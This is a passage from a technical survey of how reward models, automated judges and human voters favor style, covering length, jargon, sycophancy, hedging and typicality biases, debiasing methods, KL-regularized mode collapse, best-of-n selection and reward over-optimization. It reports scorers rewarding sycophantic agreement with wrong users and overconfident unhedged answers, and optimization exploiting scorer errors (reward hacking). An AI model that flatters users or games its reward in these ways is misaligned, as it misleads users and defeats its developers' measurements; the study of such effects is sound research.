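A reward model can give a higher score to any feature that helps predict people's choices, whatever their reasons were. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites measurements of open preference datasets in which people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time. Suppose a reward model could detect only which answer was longer, and people chose the longer one 60% of the time. The best fit would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, which correctly predicts the 60%. But an optimizer keeps whatever scores highest, so it would pick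 the longer answer every time, even though people preferred it only 60% of the time.

An automated judge doesn't need this training, because it is a general-purpose language model that follows grading instructions. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' version, it picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and briefly justifies its choice. A judge's preferences come from its general training and the wording of the instructions, and only the instructions are easy for the developer to change.

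### Five features, tested separately

Longer answers often contain more information, so a high score for long answers doesn't prove that the scorer rewards length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting answers to change mainly one feature at a time. They tested five:

- length: similar content in more words
- structure: a list in place of ordinary prose
- jargon: for example, "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about healthy blood pressure
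- sycophancy: praise for the user, or agreement with the user's opinion
- vagueness: many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The scorers compared the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human judgment.

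The paper measures skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a scorer prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the scorer's choice conflicts with the human majority. If people prefer the jargon version in 20 pairs out of 100, the ideal skew is 20%. A scorer that prefers the jargon version in 20 other pairs would also have a skew of 20%, but its miscalibration would be 40%.

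Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons on average, where random choice would give about 50%. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the jargon version 47.5% of the time, while people preferred them 33.7% and 20.9% of the time. The models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs on jargon and vagueness, but in only about 13% of the pairs on structure, where both usually chose the list.

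Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as automated judges. Their preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models did not favor sycophancy more than people did. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that automated judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

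Reward models tended to choose responses with more of the five features (average correlation +0.36), while people tended slightly to choose responses with less of them (−0.12).

The training data explains some of this. All four reward models learned from the same collection of preference pairs, Skywork. In the 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it. The jargon figure is far above the 20.9% from the rewritten pairs, probably because technical vocabulary in ordinary answers often comes with expertise. A reward model can learn to give higher scores for the vocabulary, even when a rewrite adds it without any expertise.

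Some of the human judgments are not very reliable. The published agreement rates imply that raters were unanimous on only about one in six length pairs, so different raters might have reversed some of the majorities. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. Still, people and reward models differ by about 26 points on both length and jargon, which is too much for a few close votes to explain.

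### Confidence, agreement and overcorrected length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, which make it possible to tell when a preference for style is a mistake. Four of the models were recent and close to the best available, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

The test of confidence added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good scorer that knows the subject should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five reward models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on these scores would be rewarded for dropping its hedges, whether or not it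 was right.

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy using only questions where the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors that followed. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the request, the reward models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. This is compatible with the milder finding of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose rewrites mostly made the tone more agreeable and didn't involve a wrong answer to a factual question.

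Fein and colleagues tested length bias on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a concise correct answer of about 171 words and a padded correct answer of about 477. The older reward model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The size and direction of length bias therefore depend on the scorer, which may be one reason studies of it disagree.

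### Rewards for sounding like a particular model

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favor text that resembles the writing of particular language models. For each answer y to a request x, they calculated how probable the text was according to a language model m, as an average log-probability per byte, s_m(y | x). They then subtracted the median of the same figure for a panel of other models:

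Δs_m = s_m(y | x) − median over the other models of s(y | x)

If Qwen assigns an answer a log-probability of −0.8 per byte and the other models' median is −1.0, then Δs is +0.2, and the answer is unusually typical of Qwen. Subtracting the median matters because some text is probable under every model, and a preference for such text is a separate effect called typicality bias.

The test covered 4,800 answers written by 24 models and used probabilities from ten language models. For each reward model, the absolute correlation between Δs and the reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squaring these correlations suggests that resemblance to a particular model accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

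The average effect is weak, and the test was not controlled. Some models may write better answers, in which case text resembling theirs would deserve a higher reward. But if the effect is real, training against such a scorer would pull a model towards another model's phrasing, and developers would find this harder to notice than extra length or bullet points.

### What human voters reward

Human votes also respond to style. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry formula with models in place of answers, so each model has a strength β. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

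P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z lists the style differences, and the coefficients γ, estimated from the votes, measure how much each difference counts. The ranking uses only the β values, which now estimate each model's strength with the measured style effects removed.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this to length, headers, bold text and lists. It divided the difference in length by the combined length, so a 20-token difference counted for 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. It then normalized these values to make the coefficients comparable. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When length was left out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

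With the controls applied, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In a follow-up, Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, added emoji and tone to its analysis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, though they lost only narrowly to very negative answers. The write-up suggests that some users had asked the model to insult them for fun.

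A second leaderboard shows a similar pattern for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from people using the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate the wait with more careful thought.

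These results are all observational. LMSYS notes that a worked chain of reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so the formula may be counting some real quality as style. The rewriting experiment supports this concern, because people chose the longer version only about a third of the time when the extra words added little content. Much of the apparent reward for length on leaderboards is therefore probably a reward for the added content. But people preferred lists even when the content was meant to stay the same, so a scorer that favors lists may accurately reflect voters' preferences. Quick votes don't measure whether lists help readers who go on to use the answer.

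Style control changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes still trains it on the voters' style preferences.

### Where people's tastes differ

All of these comparisons treat the majority's preference as correct, which makes less sense for open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this with Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests from real users. They had 25 people judge each example, while most preference datasets have only a few judges per example. The 31,250 judgments consist of 18,750 ratings (50 requests with 15 answers each) and 12,500 choices between pairs (50 requests with ten pairs each). People often disagreed about which answer was better.

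Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human judgments with scores from six reward models, four automated judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score was the probability it assigned to the text. The correlations were lower among answers that people rated about equally good and where the 25 people disagreed most.

Some of this fall in correlation would occur even if the scorer were equally accurate on all answers, because small errors matter more when answers have similar ratings. A small error can reverse the order of two answers with average ratings of 3.9 and 4.0, but the same error would not change the order of a pair rated 2 and 4.

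These small and unreliable differences still matter in practice because an optimizer acts on them. If 13 of 25 people prefer one poem to another, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their votes gives it a lead of only 0.08. An optimizer that always keeps the higher-scoring poem would choose it every time, and the other 12 people's preferences would have no effect.

### Which biases researchers can remove

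Fein and colleagues tried a simple correction that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, from which it calculates the score. They averaged these lists over hedged answers, averaged them again over plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction p that represents hedging. With p scaled to length 1, they then removed that direction from every answer:

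h_new = h − α(p · h)p

If h is (3, 2), p is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 2), and the score can no longer depend on the first number.

This linear correction greatly reduced the length and uncertainty biases. It also reduced bias based on an answer's position in a list of options in three of the models. In the older reward model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067 on answers unlike those used to find the direction. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, changed by less than one point.

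The correction did not work well for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other harmful side effects, apparently because the same direction also encodes useful information. Fein and colleagues expect similar difficulty in correcting the preference for particular models' styles, since that preference probably has many sources that vary with the request.

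Even when a bias can be removed, the strength of the correction matters. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward model favored high confidence on the questions it could answer. At full strength (α = 1), the correction raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at its original level.

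Other methods change the training data or the reward model's internals. Researchers often test them on RM-Bench, where each correct and incorrect answer comes in three versions, which are short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs, so a scorer that ignored style would do about equally well on both.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's results on these splits. They then gave the pairs new weights and trained the model again. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, left training alone. They found neurons whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the request, and fixed them at their median values. Fewer than 2% of the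 neurons were involved. They also tested two older corrections that use only length. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted training pairs | 73.6 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
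| FsfairX | Estimated length effect subtracted | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Neurons fixed at median | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Reweighting narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Some of the accuracy lost on Easy therefore came from choices the model had got right because of style. Subtracting the estimated effect of length overcorrected, so the reward model then did better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Fixing the neurons barely changed this reward model's results on RM-Bench, although it raised another reward model's Hard accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6%.

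*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last step of a reward model, which turns its internal representation into a score. The method learns a separate edit for each of several features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For a new set of answers, it selects the edits for the features that most affect the scores, without knowing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 18.0 points on a set of Arena votes where style conflicts with preference, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. Even with this method, accuracy on the Arena votes was only 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

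Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models against one of the reward models, once with the original rewards and once with the edited ones. Qwen3-4B's average answer was 331 words with the original rewards and 285 with the edited ones, and Llama 3.2 3B's was 318 and 291. Sycophancy also fell, from 0.08 to 0.04 for Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.03 for Llama, while quality rose for Qwen and stayed about the same for Llama. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated sycophancy and quality, so those ratings may reflect its own preferences.

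### When one bias replaces another

A correction can achieve its aim and make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs each.

With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed these problems.

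Confidence likely rose because the length penalty discourages hedges, which take up words, and reward models already favor answers without them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The experiment changed the model's weights, but a prompt optimizer with a length penalty in its score might cause the same problem by adding an instruction to be brief.

They also proved that no benchmark score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Training leads a model to produce new answers, and the corrected reward may fail on those. For the proof, they construct four starting models with the same reward model, correction and benchmark results. Training improves the first without side effects, improves the second but strengthens another bias, gives the third another bias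 without improving it, and makes the fourth worse.

Developers can tell which of these has happened by optimizing against the corrected reward and checking the new answers for changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough of this evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. The survey includes the linear correction from *One Bias After Another*, which several of the same researchers had developed. When they retested it by choosing the best of many sampled answers, it improved results for four of five reward models.

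### Many models under similar pressure

Many developers use similar scorers. The Skywork preference data used to train the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* was also used to train many of the best open reward models, and the three automated judges, from three different companies, had similar preferences for sycophancy. Developers who train models or optimize prompts against such scorers are therefore all pushing towards lists, unhedged statements and agreement with the user. Their models could develop similar styles even if no developer copied another.

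Scorers' preferences are only indirect evidence of how optimization changes a model's voice, and scorers do not all share the same preferences. Some reward models favor long answers and others penalize them. Resemblance to a particular model raises the reward from one scorer and lowers it from another. Liu and colleagues also found that the most useful corrections differed between reward models. On this evidence, convergence on confident statements is more plausible than convergence on length.

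Training two models against the same reward model may not make them more alike. When Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen and Llama, using an unedited reward model, both became wordier and more sycophantic. Their average lengths moved closer together, from 274 and 301 words to 331 and 318, but their sycophancy scores diverged, from 0.06 for both to 0.08 and 0.11. These are averages for only two small models, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how similar the answers themselves became.

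## Why optimizing a score narrows what a model says

Always keeping the higher-scoring answer turns even a slight preference into a fixed rule, as with the two poems that split readers 13 to 12. Preference training is usually less extreme because developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which also helps keep the text coherent. The penalty slows the narrowing, but small differences in score can still become large differences in what the model writes.

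### How a small lead becomes a near-certainty

The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let π_ref be the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and let π be the model in training. For a single request, with natural logarithms,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

This is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. It grows as π puts more weight on answers that are unlikely under π_ref. Training then maximizes

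E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the score of answer y, and β sets the cost of moving away from the reference model.

The problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes this kind of training as copying a target distribution. The score, the reference model and β determine the target before training starts.

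For any two answers, Z cancels out:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × exp(Δ / β), where Δ = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

The two poems' scores differ by 0.08. If the reference model is equally likely to write either, the trained model with β = 1 writes the more popular poem 52% of the time, which matches the readers' votes. This rises to 69% with β = 0.1 and 99.97% with β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, a score 0.1 higher makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Only the ratio Δ/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

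*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. A model can meet that condition and still narrow what it says, because an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ counts even though no user will ever see it.

### A target that has already collapsed

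On this analysis, much of the narrowing comes from the objective itself. With a small β, the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring answer, so better training brings the model closer to that narrow distribution. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), extends the claim to any algorithm that optimizes this objective.

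Optimizing a score can narrow what a model says even when the score is accurate. If one story deserves 0.91 and another deserves 0.90, any chance of writing the second lowers the average score, and only the penalty keeps the second from disappearing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that maximizing the average score itself causes collapse, so poor exploration and weak regularization are incomplete explanations.

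If two answers have the same score, Δ is zero and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with algebra nine times as often as with a diagram, and both methods earn full marks. The optimum keeps the nine-to-one ratio, even if the developer weakens the penalty.

Training can narrow the answers further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to reply with either 1 or 2 and gave both replies the same reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of β values ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favored. The formula predicts that the original ratio will stay the same, so it can't explain any run that settled on 2. Chance probably played a part. If early samples happen to contain more of one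 answer, training reinforces it, and later samples contain even more.

When both the scores and the starting probabilities differ, one value of β makes two answers equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In one simulation, the first answer scored 0.75 and the second 1.0, but the first started out about 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts that the first answer stays more likely at the optimum until β falls below about 0.13, when the second overtakes it. In the simulated model, this switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

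A KL-penalized target can therefore stay varied in two situations. In one, the good answers have nearly equal scores compared with β, and the reference model already gives them similar probabilities. In the other, the rarer answers score just enough higher to make up for being rare. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), creates the second situation deliberately. It chooses a good answer z that is common under the reference model, and gives every answer above a quality threshold the score

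r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Rarer good answers get larger bonuses, and at the optimum all good answers are equally likely. With this change, in many runs on the 1-or-2 task, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often.

In their test on chat requests, ordinary training reduced variety much less than the formula might suggest. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model using two standard methods, GRPO and RLOO. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 and 3.88 afterwards, a change well within the uncertainty of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 and 0.192, while variety in word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497 and 0.514. The two versions of MARA reached 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers but did no better than the standard methods on variety in meaning. Real training often stops far short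 of the optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which training pushes a model better than it describes the result.

Reversing the KL penalty reduces the narrowing but does not prevent it. The reversed form, KL(π_ref ‖ π), has a reputation for preserving variety because it heavily penalizes a model for dropping answers that the reference model gives. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit on how much variety survives. If the best strategy outscores every other by at least Δ and starts with probability ν, the others end up with a total probability of at most β(1 − ν)/Δ, where β is the penalty's weight. With ν = 0.2, Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, their share falls from 80% to 8% or less. The usual penalty would leave them at most about 0.02%.

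All of this concerns training that maximizes a score. Supervised fine-tuning instead reaches its optimum when the model matches the distribution of the example answers, so it doesn't inherently favor a single answer. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on human survey responses and human solutions to coding problems. On the coding problems, some models' solutions were at first less varied than the human solutions, and others' were more varied. Fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level of variety.

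### How typicality bias breaks ties

Many requests, such as one for a joke, have a large number of equally good answers. If those answers all had the same score, the optimum would not change their relative proportions. But people may prefer text that feels familiar or is easy to read, and a score learned from their choices would then differ between equally good answers.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method for restoring variety, call this typicality bias. They use the reference model's probabilities as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

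r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the request. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The noise cancels because it is the same for every answer to a request. For equally useful answers, the last factor also cancels, leaving the original probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes that power greater than one, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely.

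Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and training changes the probabilities to about 95.2%, 4.4% and 0.4%. Two users who ask for a joke would then get the same one 91% of the time, compared with 38% before training. With β = 1, the power is only 1.5, and the probabilities become about 58%, 27% and 15%.

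The same sharpening can make two models more alike or easier to tell apart. Suppose a second model starts with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, so that A is its most likely joke too. Sharpening both models raises the chance that they tell the same joke from 37% to 78%. If the second model instead starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so that B is its most likely joke, the chance falls from 34% to 8%. Typicality bias therefore makes each model's output less varied in both cases, but it makes the models more alike only if they have the same most likely joke. This may often be true of models pretrained on similar text.

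Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two base models, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer people had rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of an answer being rated more helpful by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

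The effect went in the same direction in four more preference datasets. In samples of 2,500 pairs, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 made the choices in one of those datasets, so the result isn't only about human raters.

There is good evidence of some bias, but the size of the bias is much less certain. The main fit had typicality as its only predictor, so part of α may reflect real quality or a preference for a certain length. For example, one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more probable.

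A second difficulty is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimates use the average per token. For two answers of 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.1 per token is a total difference of 20. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, using the total would multiply the odds by exp(114), which is more than 10^49. Using the average multiplies them by about 1.8, or by about 300 if β is 0.01. The estimates support the direction of the argument, but putting them straight into the formula would not reliably predict how far a model will collapse.

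### Changing weights, choosing samples and rewriting prompts

Wahi compares three ways of applying a score: training the weights, choosing the best of several samples, and rewriting the prompt.

Training can shift probability freely among answers, so a phrase the model almost never used can become routine. The KL penalty directly limits that shift.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. If a scorer ranks the three jokes in the order A, B, C, the best of four samples is A 93.8% of the time, B 6.1% and C 0.2%. Drawing four samples narrows the output almost as much as the training did in the constructed example.

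Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this method has a limited reach:

KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With four samples, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.64 on the KL divergence. Earlier papers mistakenly treated the formula as exact. Suppose a model has only two answers, each with a probability of one half, and the scorer prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the second answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the samples rarely repeat, as with long texts and a small n.

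Best-of-n also can't return an answer that the model didn't produce. With 16 samples, a flaw that appears in one answer in 10,000 will appear in at most 0.16% of outputs, however highly the scorer rates it, though drawing more samples raises that limit.

Prompt optimization has no comparable limit. A developer can cap the length of a prompt or the number of edits, but this restricts the text of the instructions, not the behavior they produce. A one-line instruction to answer only in verse can change every reply, even though a page of other advice may change almost nothing.

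In Rios-Sialer's love stories, the score for a male nurse was 0.02 without the words "his partner" and 0.87 with them. Treating these scores as probabilities gives a KL divergence of about 3.0 for that one detail, and the divergence for the complete stories must be at least as large. Choosing the best of 50 samples produces a divergence of at most 2.93, so adding the two words changed the model's output more than choosing from 50 stories could.

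Part of the reasoning behind the formula for π* applies to prompt optimization, but the formula itself does not, because a prompt can't produce every possible distribution and the optimizers usually have no KL penalty. Suppose one prompt always produces answers that score 0.9, and another produces a mixture, half scoring 0.9 and half 0.8. The optimizer picks the first because its average is higher, 0.90 to 0.85, even if readers would have enjoyed the variety. If all the answers score the same, the prompts tie, and the score does nothing to preserve variety.

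Many systems use more than one of these methods, and the effects can compound. Suppose 1% of a model's answers begin "It is well established that", and a scorer always ranks those answers first. Choosing the best of eight samples raises the share to 7.7%. If an optimized prompt first raises it to 20%, the best of eight has the phrase 83% of the time. Training a new model on the selected answers could then make the pattern permanent. Wahi points out that the limit on how far best-of-n selection can shift a model's answers is measured from the model with its new prompt, so it does not limit the distance from the original behavior.

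### Why distance alone does not rank the risks

The method that moves a model furthest is not always the most vulnerable to reward hacking. Wahi gives a small example. A model has three equally likely answers, all of them worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second answer 1 point and the others 0, so the model's average score is already a third of a point too high.

One method can shift the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280. This moves probability away from the overrated answer, so the method can never raise the overestimate above one third. Another method can shift them only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a KL divergence of 0.013. This change is much smaller, but it raises the overestimate to 0.40.

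Distance from the starting model does limit how much the scorer's average overestimate can grow. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, and the KL divergence from the starting model is d, the average overestimate can change by at most M√(d/2). In the second case M is 1 and the limit is 0.082, while the actual increase was 0.067. A developer who can measure d can use this inequality to guarantee a limit on the damage, but not to tell which of two methods will do more.

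Two methods can be ranked fairly when one can produce every distribution that the other can. The broader method's worst possible overestimate is then at least as large as the narrower one's. But the broader method may never find its worst case, while the narrower one may find its own quickly.

### The over-optimization curve

Optimizing even a perfect score can narrow what a model says. If the score is flawed, the answers the model converges on may also be worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead of people to supply the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these, then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models.

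The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, to take invented values, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, or roughly 150 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

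"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that larger reward models and more preference data both gave better results. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the paper warns that this result might depend on the settings used. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar effect, so the paper concludes that KL should not be used to compare the two methods. This agrees with Wahi's counterexample.

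Simple noise would not make the gold score fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of every gain in the measured score would be real, and the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly. A decline means that the smaller model's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer, and that optimization is selecting those answers.

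*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline from overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimizing with a given amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

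√min(log M, K)

Once the KL budget K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimization brings no further gain and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies about twice the KL budget but raises the achievable gain by only 41%. In tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

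An imperfect score doesn't have to produce this curve. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Wahi's own illustration gets two of these patterns from the same five answers by changing only where the scorer is wrong:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
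|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true quality starts at 0.31. Score A overrates two rare answers, d and e. As the number of samples grows, best-of-n at first returns the good answer c more often, and quality rises to 0.68. With many more samples it returns e almost every time, and quality falls towards 0.10. Under the KL-regularized optimum, quality also rises, to 0.67, and then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05.

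Score B overrates answer a, which the model already gives half the time, so quality falls from the start under both methods. Wahi also modeled prompting with a simple formula that limited how far the probabilities could shift. The limit helped with score A, where quality ended at 0.60, but not with score B, where it ended at 0.04.

A scorer that overrates one of a model's existing habits, such as a stock opening or needless padding, resembles score B, so optimizing for it may bring no early improvement. But this illustration uses a formula, not a real prompt optimizer. Wahi's production incident followed neither pattern, since precision stayed the same.

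## How alike model outputs are and how that is measured

In theory, optimizing a score narrows what a model writes. Checking how far this has happened requires a measure of similarity, but the common measures can give opposite results for the same texts. This is because two answers can express the same idea in different words, or disagree while sharing nearly every word. The studies below compared trained models on ordinary prompts or examined people who write with such models, and none ran a prompt optimizer.

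### Four measures of variety

The simplest measure counts words. Take several answers to the same request and divide the number of different words by the total number of words. A low ratio suggests repetition, but long texts always have a low ratio, because common words recur in any writing. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length by comparing the count with what a random draw would give. If the answers contain C words in total, N of them different, and the vocabulary has V words, then

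EAD = N / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C))

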